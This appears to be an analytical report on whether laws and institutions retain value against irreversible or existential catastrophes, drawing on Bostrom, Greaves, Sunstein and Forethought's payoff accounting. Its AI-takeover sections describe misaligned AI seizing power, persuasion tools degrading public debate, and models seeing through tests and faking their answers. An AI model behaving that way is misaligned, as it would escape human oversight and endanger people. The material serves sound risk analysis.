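# Whether governance and policy have value when a catastrophe cannot be reversed

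## The question and the terms it depends on

Societies manage large dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, partly through governance, which includes laws, standards, agreements, institutions and oversight. Much of this depends on people surviving the event. For example, a law that makes a laboratory liable for releasing a dangerous virus can be enforced only if an injured person can sue, a court can hear the case and the laboratory can pay. If the virus kills everyone, none of this is possible. The question is what a law is worth if the event it covers would leave nobody to apply it.

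One answer is that governance has little value when a catastrophe cannot be reversed, so effort should go into prevention instead. The strength of this answer depends a good deal on what "governance" and "value" mean. If governance means courts, fines and compensation, it looks like an alternative to prevention. In its broad sense, governance also includes rules and bodies that act before or during a harm, such as the licence a laboratory needs before it may handle a dangerous virus, the inspector who checks the laboratory's seals, and the agreement under which neighbouring states report outbreaks to each other. The broad sense is more useful for judging the argument, and it includes much of prevention. A policy may also have value beyond lowering the chance of disaster, because it may improve the world if no disaster comes, or improve what follows one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*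 argues that many interventions rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value.

The expected value of a policy is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, the same as a policy that is certain to save a thousand.

A catastrophe is an event that does harm on a very large scale. Most catastrophes have survivors, who hold inquiries and rewrite the rules. Existential catastrophes are a narrower class. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the term to the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom sorts risks by scope, from one person up to all future generations, and by severity,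 from barely noticeable to crushing. Existential risks are those that would do crushing harm to all or nearly all future generations.

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to explain why that corner deserves its own name. Compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom adds that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for that long, there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Not every ethical theory counts those unlived lives as a loss. The gap between the two wars still matters for governance, because the first would leave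 one per cent of today's population, some eighty million people, and the second would leave no one. The survivors of the first war could have courts, stores of seed and a government of some kind, and they could use rules written for them in advance.

### What makes an outcome irreversible

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot also have used the land for something else that May. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. The word is useful only when the speaker specifies what people would want to restore.

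Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 articles in which one or both concepts were important to the research, and found that about three quarters gave no explicit definition. They also found two senses of irreversibility in use. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible if it cannot be reversed within a span of time that matters to people, though it may reverse over a longer one. In the categorical sense, the change can never be reversed, and extinction is the standard example.

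The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a disturbed state in its latest glossary as irreversible on a given time scale if natural processes take substantially longer than that to restore the earlier state. Buhr and colleagues point to two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If an ice sheet took 3,000 years to grow back, its loss would be irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the 10,000-year ethical horizon.

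The glossary's reference to natural processes also leaves out repair by people, which somebody judging a policy most needs to know about. Bostrom's usage is more suitable here, because he calls a future "irremediably" flawed when nobody can feasibly put it right later. This report generalises his usage and defines an irreversible outcome as one that nobody will be able to undo at any feasible cost. Every claim of irreversibility is therefore a forecast about what later people, with later tools, will manage. Deciding what is "feasible" also involves a judgment about how much repair is worth. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, leaves room for a similar judgment, because a loss can be irreparable either when nothing would restore the earlier state or when whatever people can do is not enough. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates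 thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The definition adopted here is partly evaluative, so two people who agree on all the physics may still disagree about whether an outcome is irreversible.

Outcomes can meet this definition for quite different reasons. Some are physically impossible to undo: nobody can bring back the dead. (Strictly, even this is a matter of probability. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of rival definitions, remarks that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. No plan can count on one.)

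Some outcomes are irreversible only because they are too expensive to undo. Sunstein sees this kind of irreversibility as a continuum. People can often return developed land to its earlier state, and even lost forests can come back, but the cost is sometimes prohibitive. The line between reversible and irreversible depends on wealth and technology, so a policy that makes repair cheaper can make an irreversible outcome reversible.

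Other outcomes are irreversible because they leave nobody to undo them, however easy the repair would be. Fixing a burnt-out transformer is routine for an engineer, but the damage is permanent if no engineers are left. The liability statute in the opening example fails because no people are left. It would not fail in the same way if the damage were permanent but the courts were still operating.

### Five cases

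Human extinction is the clearest case. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the time the Earth has left, and less likely still if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. He also sees no guarantee that the successors would have the qualities people have reason to value. Even if they did, a new species would not undo the loss of the old one. Greaves explains that the definition needs the word "premature" because physics will eventually end humanity whatever anybody does. The definition also needs a broad reading of "humanity", so that gradual evolution into a different species does not count as a disaster.

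A collapse without recovery is hard to classify. Suppose a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. This meets the definition of irreversible, but only because the scenario stipulates that recovery never comes. Bostrom observes that one would ordinarily expect people to rebuild, even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need an even stranger cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill everybody, and unaffected by what each generation learned from the last. People living through a collapse would not know whether it was permanent, so they would have every reason to keep governing themselves as though it were not.

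A stable world dictatorship is also a hard case for the definition, for a different reason. It is the usual example of lock-in, the process by which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Many people are alive under the regime, and its rulers could end it at any time by resigning. The outcome is irreversible because no one will ever have both the power and the will to undo it. A claim of lock-in is therefore a very strong forecast, since it covers people's motives as well as their capacities through every succession. Writers who find it plausible generally have in mind some technology that removes the usual ways in which regimes fall, such as powerful AI in one of Greaves's examples. Bostrom's chart of risks places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential category, though it would be just as oppressive while it lasted.

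The loss of a species, by contrast, is probably permanent but is not an existential catastrophe. Permanence also doesn't determine how serious a loss is. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible and calls for no special precautions. He adds that people who mourn a species mean that something unique has gone, which is more than saying that the loss is large. The institutions that failed to protect the species still exist and can protect the next one.

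Whether a severe but survivable pandemic counts as irreversible also depends on how it is described, because each death is permanent but the interruption to schooling, trade and population growth may not be. Bostrom notes that the Spanish flu and both world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century, which bears on whether humanity as a whole could recover. After such a pandemic, governments can pay compensation, investigate the cause and change the rules for laboratories and markets.

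Human extinction is permanent and leaves nobody who can act, but the other cases show that damage can be permanent while people who can act remain. The extinct species and the pandemic's victims cannot be brought back, yet governance continues. The dictatorship still has laws, officials and police, and the problem is the purpose they serve. The argument that nobody is left to govern because a catastrophe is irreversible is therefore sound for human extinction but needs further premises for everything else.

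### The point of no return

People may lose the ability to avert an outcome well before it happens. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument about AI takeover in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People planning careers in AI safety ask when AI systems might take control of the world, and they tend to picture a visible event in which machines give orders and monopolise force. Kokotajlo argues that they should plan around the date when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might be years before the familiar milestones.

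He offers three illustrations. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and kept it confined, but nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other developers will soon release their own agents, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. Conquest might take years after that, but the outcome would already be settled. In the second, narrower AI systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

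These stories largely describe a loss of the ability to govern. The second and third depend on a political system that can no longer decide to act, and even the first depends on a lack of time to reach an agreement with competitors. They are illustrations, not evidence that events will go this way. If something like them is right, a law that would have worked early may be impossible to pass later, even while every visible institution is still standing.

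Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point. Ord's example is climate change, where the effects lag so far behind their causes that the world could pass the point of no return before the damage arrives. He recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" instead of the time of the event.

Critics who replied to Kokotajlo objected to the idea of a single date. One argued that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on the net, since a stronger net can catch the ball later in its fall. In practice, people usually lose influence gradually, through many events, and anyone pessimistic about AI might think that most of it was lost long ago. Another reply pointed out that knowledge grows over the same years, so people may get better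 at using the influence they still have.

The objection seems right about the metaphysics but less damaging to the advice. Kokotajlo concedes in the essay that control might slip away over several years, and might have begun to do so already. His definition is also relative, since it concerns what a particular group can still do. The objection does rule out a single deadline for everybody, because each policy has its own. A mission to push an asteroid off course must leave long before the impact, while an evacuation order can wait until the last days. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate stops being an option sooner than an emergency power that a minister can use overnight. So the claim that "it is too late for governance" is incomplete until the speaker names the policy. Choosing a policy when such deadlines are uncertain and the policy itself may be hard to undo is a separate problem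 in decision theory.

### What happens and what becomes likely

The word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous. Greaves asks whether an event counts as a catastrophe because of what it actually leads to (an *ex post* definition) or because of what it makes likely (an *ex ante* one).

On the *ex post* version, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody can be sure at the time which events qualify. If a totalitarian regime took over the world with the help of AI and looked permanent, observers would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if it fell after thirty years. Helping a stranger across the road might also count as an existential catastrophe, if it led through a chain of accidents to a world dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this odd but not obviously harmful, since it gives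 nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

The alternative replaces value with expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed. Greaves makes it exact. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E<sub>C</sub>(V) > α × [E(V) − E<sub>X</sub>(V)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E<sub>C</sub>(V) is its expected value if C happens, E<sub>X</sub>(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but would accept 50. In words: the event must destroy most of what immediate extinction would destroy.

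The two versions give different answers in one of her examples, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it. To use invented numbers, if the future is worth 100 before the takeover, 0 after extinction, 5 under permanent dictatorship and 100 again if the regime falls, its expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. The takeover loses about 94 of the original 100, so it is an existential catastrophe on the *ex ante* definition from the day it happens. On the *ex post* definition there is around a 99 per cent chance that it is one, and if a revolt succeeded, it would turn out never to have been one.

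The same example shows a problem with defining humanity's "potential" as the best future still possible. That future remains possible while the hatch is open, so under this definition the dictatorship has destroyed no potential. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

Greaves uses a case called "Secret lock-in" to test which probabilities should be used to calculate expected value. AI technology has made a world dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still has hope, which is reasonable on their evidence. If the public then discovers the truth, expected value based on the public's evidence collapses at that moment. Simply updating the probabilities on the news therefore makes the discovery look like the catastrophe, though intuitively the catastrophe was the takeover. Greaves gets the intuitive result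 by considering what an event would cause and setting aside what it would reveal, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Another option is to use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, in the sense in which President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She leans towards imaging but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

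Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, which expected value alone does not guarantee. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people within one century, after which life returns to normal. The harm could equal that of extinction, but society would survive and could pass laws to prevent it from happening again.

These distinctions affect when governance stops helping. On the *ex ante* definition, useful work can remain after an existential catastrophe has happened. Under the dictatorship with the escape hatch, raising the chance of overthrow from 1 to 2 per cent would lift expected value from 5.95 to 6.9, a gain of nearly a hundredth of everything at stake before the takeover. An underground network might do this, or a constitutional rule about succession that the regime neglected to abolish. On the *ex post* definition, the value is lost,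 but nobody living under the regime can be certain of it, and in "Secret lock-in" the resistance is right to keep trying although it will fail. Only extinction makes governance useless on both definitions.

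## Three ways a policy can pay off

A policy can provide much of its benefit before a catastrophe, even one that would cause extinction. A treaty on dangerous laboratories may lower the chance that a deadly virus escapes. It may also improve the world in which no virus escapes, for instance if its inspections make ordinary medical research more reliable. Neither benefit depends on anyone surviving a disaster. To judge a policy's value against an irreversible catastrophe, one has to count its benefits separately and determine which of them irreversibility removes.

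The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi supply most of the accounting in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which came out in January 2026. They compare an action with a baseline in which the time or money behind it goes to waste. Let P be the probability that the world avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the world if it does. With 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with the policy, the policy's overall impact is

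(P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>)K<sub>0</sub> + P<sub>1</sub>(K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>0</sub>)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first product "existential impact". This is the preventive payoff, the gain from changing the probability of catastrophe. They call the second "trajectory impact". This is the trajectory payoff, the gain from changing the value of the world in which no catastrophe occurs. If a world that suffers the catastrophe is given a value of zero, expected value is P<sub>1</sub>K<sub>1</sub> with the policy and P<sub>0</sub>K<sub>0</sub> without it. Adding and subtracting P<sub>1</sub>K<sub>0</sub> in the difference between the two gives the formula.

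Both products measure value relative to a future in which catastrophe is certain, which scores zero. K is the difference in value between that future and one in which the world avoids catastrophe. Moving the zero point does not change how policies rank. But keeping catastrophe at zero both with and without the policy assumes that nothing done beforehand can make the aftermath better or worse.

### Two policies compared

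Suppose K<sub>0</sub>, the expected value of a surviving world as things stand, is 100. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion to a series of essays on improving the long-run future, assumes for illustration that a surviving world's expected value is 10 per cent of the best feasible value. The best feasible value here would then be 1,000.

Policy A raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and changes nothing else. Its preventive payoff is 0.02 × 100, or 2. Policy B raises K from 100 to 103 and does not change the chance of survival. Its trajectory payoff is 3 multiplied by the chance that the world survives, which is 2.4 if that chance is 80 per cent and 0.3 if it is 10 per cent. The two policies are worth the same when the chance of survival is two thirds. Someone who thinks the chance is higher than that should choose B, and someone who thinks it is lower should choose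 A, even if they agree completely about what each policy does.

The comparison assumes that policy A raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points however great the danger, which may be unrealistic. If A instead removed a tenth of the risk, it would still add 2 points when the chance of survival was 80 per cent, but it would add 9 points when the chance was 10 per cent.

The value of the average surviving world may also overstate what prevention saves. The *Supplement* imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it can expect to reach 19 per cent of the best feasible value, with a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. If it is badly run, it can expect to reach 1 per cent, with a 38 per cent risk. The average value is 10 per cent. But if a policy did stop a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was badly run, so the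 future it rescued is worth only about 1.9 per cent on average, about a fifth of the original estimate. Forethought calls this debatable, because higher risk could instead go with a more valuable future. If computing power can yield far more capability than people now get from it, AI takeover becomes more likely, but a future that avoids takeover could also be richer.

MacAskill and Assadi's formula still holds in such a case. The shortfall appears as a negative trajectory payoff, because the rescued worlds lower the average of K<sub>1</sub>. But a measure that only prevents the catastrophe leaves people with a badly run world, which better institutions might have improved as well as protected.

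### Adding the aftermath

A catastrophe with survivors has an aftermath, and a policy may improve it. The *Supplement* writes down a term for futures in which the world fails to survive, then sets it to zero by stipulation. To keep the term, let L be the expected value of the world after a catastrophe. Expected value is then PK + (1 − P)L, and the full change a policy makes is

(P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>)(K<sub>0</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>) + P<sub>1</sub>(K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − P<sub>1</sub>)(L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>)

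This extension is this report's own algebra, not MacAskill and Assadi's. The last product is the aftermath payoff, which is the improvement in what follows a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe still happens. The preventive payoff also changes, because avoiding a catastrophe gains only the difference in value between a world without it and a world after it. Prevention is therefore worth less when the aftermath is tolerable.

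If extinction leaves nothing of value, L is zero with or without the policy, so the aftermath payoff is also zero. The preventive and trajectory payoffs are the same as in the original formula. Policy B does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, which would kill everyone, but it is still worth 2.4 if the chance of survival is 80 per cent.

A policy's aftermath payoff can be zero even if the aftermath has value. Bostrom doubts that another intelligent species would replace humanity, but Forethought thinks it more likely than not that other life on Earth would develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. Suppose that possibility makes L worth 20. Policy A's payoff falls from 2 to 1.6, because extinction now destroys less, and B's is unchanged. The aftermath payoff stays at zero, because a human law would hardly affect what the new species did millions of years later.

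Policy C leaves P and K unchanged and raises L from 0 to 5. It might be a response and resilience measure, such as a store of seed or a set of rules for the survivors of a nuclear war.

| Chance of avoiding the catastrophe | A: survival up 2 points | B: K from 100 to 103 | C: L from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |

Someone who thinks the catastrophe is very likely has little reason to work on B, but C may be worth more to them than A. This holds only if the catastrophe leaves survivors. If everyone dies, C is worth nothing, however likely the catastrophe is.

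### Prevention at too high a price

In MacAskill and Assadi's case "Strong World Government", the preventive and trajectory payoffs conflict. In the scenario, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times.

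On the scale of 100, the world without the new government is worth 0.99 × 100, or 99, and the world with it is worth 95. The preventive payoff is +1 and the trajectory payoff is −5, for a net loss of 4. Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, recommends the world government all the same. (Whether existential risk should dominate in this way is a dispute about priorities in general.)

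The result depends on the numbers MacAskill and Assadi stipulate and on the loss being permanent. With the same 5 per cent loss, the world government would break even if it removed an extinction risk of 5 per cent, and would be worth having if it removed a larger one. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Assadi suggest explicit reauthorisation clauses for major international laws and treaties, so that states must periodically decide whether to renew them. Suppose such a clause had some chance of ending the world government soon after the danger had passed, with no lasting harm. The government would then be worth 95 plus 5 times that chance, which exceeds 99 only if the chance is better than 80 per cent. That is a high chance to expect from a clause meant to make an authoritarian government give up power.

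### Governance as a means, prevention as an effect

The world government in this case is a form of governance, and it does prevent extinction, but its other effects make it a bad choice. Governance is a means, and prevention (a lower chance of catastrophe) is one effect it can have. A planner who decides to spend everything on prevention still has to choose the means, and a treaty may be one of the best.

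Some prevention needs little governance. Forethought's *Supplement* observes that a single company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, subsidise ultraviolet lighting that disinfects indoor air, or pay for research on aligning AI without anyone else's agreement. Measures to improve the long-run future more often require regulation, and perhaps international regulation, which is harder to achieve. So a person may have good reasons to prefer technical work to treaties, but both are means of prevention, and the choice depends on which would lower the risk more for the same effort.

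Many governance measures also have more than one effect. MacAskill and Assadi propose international agreements on AI regulation, or caps on computing power, to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and give people longer to deliberate. They also propose institutions under which no single country or company dominates the technology. They note that such measures might sometimes prevent an existential catastrophe and might improve the future in less drastic ways. An agreement to share control of powerful AI could make a permanent dictatorship less likely. Even if no dictator would have emerged without it, the agreement could give more people a say in how societies use AI.

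One institution can have all three payoffs. An international agency might inspect high-risk laboratories, publish disease data that doctors use every day, and keep vaccine stocks for a severe outbreak. Suppose it raises the chance of avoiding a terrible but survivable pandemic from 80 to 81 per cent, the value of a world without the pandemic from 100 to 101, and the value of a world after it from 40 to 42. The preventive payoff is 0.01 × (100 − 40), or 0.6. The trajectory payoff is 0.81 × 1, or 0.81, and the aftermath payoff is 0.19 × 2, or 0.38. The agency is therefore worth 1.79 in all.

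If the pandemic would instead kill everyone, the world afterward has zero value with or without the agency, so the vaccine stocks no longer provide an aftermath payoff. But the preventive payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, because each pandemic avoided now saves the whole 100. The total rises slightly, to 1.81, though with other numbers it could fall. Irreversibility removes one of the agency's benefits and increases another, so it does not by itself determine whether the agency becomes more or less valuable.

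When a policy has large effects, the division of its value between prevention and trajectory is partly a convention. If a political reform turned the *Supplement*'s badly run world into its well-run one, survival would rise from 62 to 98 per cent, and the value of a surviving world would rise from 1 to 19 per cent of the best feasible. Expected value would rise by 18 points. Under MacAskill and Assadi's formula, 0.36 of those points count as prevention and 17.64 as trajectory, because the extra survival is valued at the old, low K. One could just as well value it at the new K, in which case 6.84 points would count as prevention and 11.16 as trajectory.

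The labels also depend on which catastrophe P refers to. A vaccine that stops a pandemic from killing a hundred million people has a preventive payoff if P is the chance of avoiding that pandemic, but mainly a trajectory payoff if P is the chance of avoiding extinction. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to steer humanity's trajectory.

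### If people survive an AI takeover

An existential catastrophe can leave people alive, and then the aftermath payoff may not be zero. MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. The takeover might be as hard to undo as extinction, but how the AI treated the survivors would still matter to them.

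Estimates of whether anyone would survive vary widely. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that, if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of all living people would die in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. By default, AIs with total power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight motive might be enough, whether it came from the AIs' own preferences or from deals with other powers. The notes put the chance of such a motive at perhaps 85 per cent, while a reader who replied put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The notes warn that the topic is very speculative, and nobody has data that could settle which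 figure is closer.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that everyone dying is overwhelmingly more likely, and that most scenarios with survivors are catastrophic too. Someone who sees a friend about to drink poison shouts that it will kill him, and does not stop to discuss the doctor who might save him but leave him paralysed. Redwood Research agrees that survivors would have lost control of their future, which would probably be much less good. The two sides disagree much more about how many people would survive than about whether the outcome would be acceptable.

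For the long-run future, the size of the aftermath payoff depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The *Supplement* concedes that, from many perspectives, a world under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. It therefore counts a future as a catastrophe if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100 per cent is the value of a best feasible future. On the scale used for policies A and B, where the maximum is 1,000, that band runs from −1 to 1. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, raising L from 0 to the top of the band is worth 0.2, a tenth of what A is worth. A takeover that left a future worth 50 would not count as a catastrophe. Efforts to improve that future would be worth just as much, but they would count towards the trajectory payoff instead.

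Some researchers have looked for ways to make a takeover less bad. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests studying how training shapes an AI system's dispositions, in the hope that some could be influenced even if full alignment failed. One aim is to avoid spite, a desire to frustrate what others want for its own sake, which could make a takeover worse than extinction. Another is to instill some concern for people getting what they want. An AI that cared about resources across the universe could give humanity the solar system and give up almost nothing. A third is to encourage a readiness to bargain while people still had a chance of winning, so both sides could avoid a war.

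These plans might not work, because developers cannot stage a situation in which people have really lost control, and good behaviour learned in staged situations may not carry over to a real one. *Project Ideas* includes a last resort in which developers train several models, test them all and deploy the one that does best, but it warns that the models might see through the tests and fake their answers. It also rates all of these options as much worse than successful alignment. The *Supplement* adds the related idea of choosing the values that developers aim to give an AI so that the future would be good whether or not people kept control. This could pay off even if the AI killed everyone, provided one thinks that what it went on to create could have value. The aftermath payoff is exactly zero after human extinction only if nothing that a policy could influence matters from then on.

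The payoff can look much larger if we count only people alive today. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20 per cent and, as Redwood Research guesses, a takeover would kill half of about eight billion people. Cutting the chance of takeover by 2 points would save 80 million lives in expectation. Leaving that chance unchanged but lowering the expected share killed from 50 to 40 per cent would save 160 million. Redwood Research mentions one way a policy might lower that share. AIs might kill many people in failed takeover attempts, perhaps with a pandemic, and precautions that could not stop the final takeover might still limit those deaths. The 10-point drop is invented, though, and counting lives leaves out what the survivors would lose by living under a power they could never remove.

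## The argument that governance is worthless once the outcome is irreversible

Nobody can repeal, amend or enforce anything after human extinction. From there it is a short way to the view that governance hardly matters against such a disaster:

1. After an irreversible outcome, no policy can change it.
2. A policy that cannot change an outcome brings no benefit with respect to it.
3. So governance brings no benefit after an irreversible outcome.
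4. So effort spent on governance today is worth little against such outcomes.

This argument is reconstructed from parts that different writers hold, and no published work seems to defend all four steps together. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, comes close to the first three steps when he says that people cannot manage existential risks by waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage, but he rejects the fourth. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI and the law, reaches something like the fourth step for AI. It argues that regulators could not identify the dangerous research or verify a ban, but these reasons don't depend on the harm being irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, wrote in 2022 that AI governance was not going to work, mainly because nobody had a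 technical solution for it to build on.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 is true by definition if "change" means "undo", but false if it means "alter in some respect". Even if nobody can undo a permanent dictatorship, a policy adopted under it could alter how much people have to eat.

Whether step 2 is true depends on what "change" means. If it means "undo", step 2 is the claim that a policy brings no benefit unless it can undo the outcome, which is false whenever people live on and their lives can go better or worse. If it means "alter in any respect", step 2 is plausible but step 1 no longer holds. The exception is extinction, where both steps are true on either meaning because nobody can bring humanity back and no lives are left to improve.

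Some irreversible outcomes leave people whom governance can still help. Bostrom's examples of a "terminal" outcome for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Rules about food, visits and medical care do nothing for the dead, but they matter a great deal to a prisoner with no prospect of release, even though they cannot shorten the sentence. The inspector who checks that the guards follow those rules matters to the prisoner too. People under a permanent dictatorship are in the prisoner's position.

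Several kinds of existential catastrophe leave somebody in that position. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues in some form but never develops into a far more capable, technologically enhanced civilisation. In a "shriek", such a civilisation does arise but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", it changes gradually and irrevocably until almost nothing that people value remains. Only a bang leaves nobody by definition. A policy's benefit to people living after a crunch may be tiny compared with what humanity has lost, and someone who cares only about the very long run might treat it as zero. But step 2 is the stronger claim that there is no benefit at all.

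Step 3 also goes further than the earlier steps justify. They support the claim that governance brings no benefit *with respect to* the irreversible outcome, but step 3 drops that qualification. The qualification matters because, after one species is lost, laws can still protect the species that remain.

Even if the argument concerns extinction alone and steps 1 to 3 are sound, step 4 doesn't follow without the extra premise that governance acts only after the event. That premise is false, because licences, inspections and arms treaties act before it.

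The gap is easier to see if the same argument is applied to asteroids. Spacecraft bring no benefit after an asteroid has killed everyone, because they can't change the outcome by then. Nobody would conclude from this that effort spent today on deflecting asteroids is worth little, because a deflection mission leaves before the impact. The same is true of vaccines, research on aligning AI, and prevention in general. If step 4 followed, it would count against prevention exactly as much as against governance, so it could not be a reason to move money from one to the other.

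If "governance" meant only courts, fines and compensation, the conclusion would hold for extinction, but it would no longer apply to treaties and licences. A better argument would replace the false premise with a weaker and much more plausible one, that governance usually gets much of its value from correcting mistakes after they have done harm. Bostrom explains why this weaker premise matters.

### When nobody can learn from the mistake

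Bostrom observes that people learned to handle most dangers by trial and error. His examples include dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, and the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal. Such disasters happened many times, and customs and institutions adjusted. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so a reactive approach is unworkable. He adds that people cannot necessarily rely on institutions, moral norms or national security policies that grew out of experience with other risks. Even fear may be a poor guide, since nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster befall humanity.

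Irreversibility reduces what one can expect from a law. Safety rules often begin as guesses and improve through failure. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cause and the regulator rewrites the rule. A rule against an existential risk has to be good enough before the failure that would expose its faults, so it will probably be worse than a mature aviation rule that took as much effort to write. But engineers also learn from crashes. A containment system or an alignment method that has to work the first time has the same disadvantage, so the loss of trial and error lowers the value of both law and technical work. It favours technical work only if engineers are better than lawmakers at getting things right in advance, which may be true for some hazards but does not follow from irreversibility.

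Bostrom argues for acting earlier because nobody can learn from an existential disaster after it happens. He calls for anticipating new threats, taking decisive preventive action, and accepting the economic costs and moral burdens of that action. Much of that action is governance. Reducing existential risk is a global public good: everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing, so markets may supply too little of it. Bostrom therefore says that countries may have to act internationally, and that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to counter a major existential risk. He starts from much the same premise as the four-step argument but concludes that more governance is needed.

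Foresight can also fail to prevent a bad outcome. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Some risks also cannot be tested safely. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but running the test was not a safe way to find out. Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk given what was known then, and he thinks that decisions have to rest on estimates made with the knowledge available at the time.

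Bostrom's remark about errors is too strong if it covers every error on the way to a catastrophe. People may learn a good deal from a leak that kills ten people, even if nobody would survive to learn from a larger one. Bostrom partly concedes this in a footnote, which says that impacts by smaller meteors help researchers estimate the chance of a species-destroying one, though he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. How often societies get usable warnings, and whether they act on them, are empirical questions.

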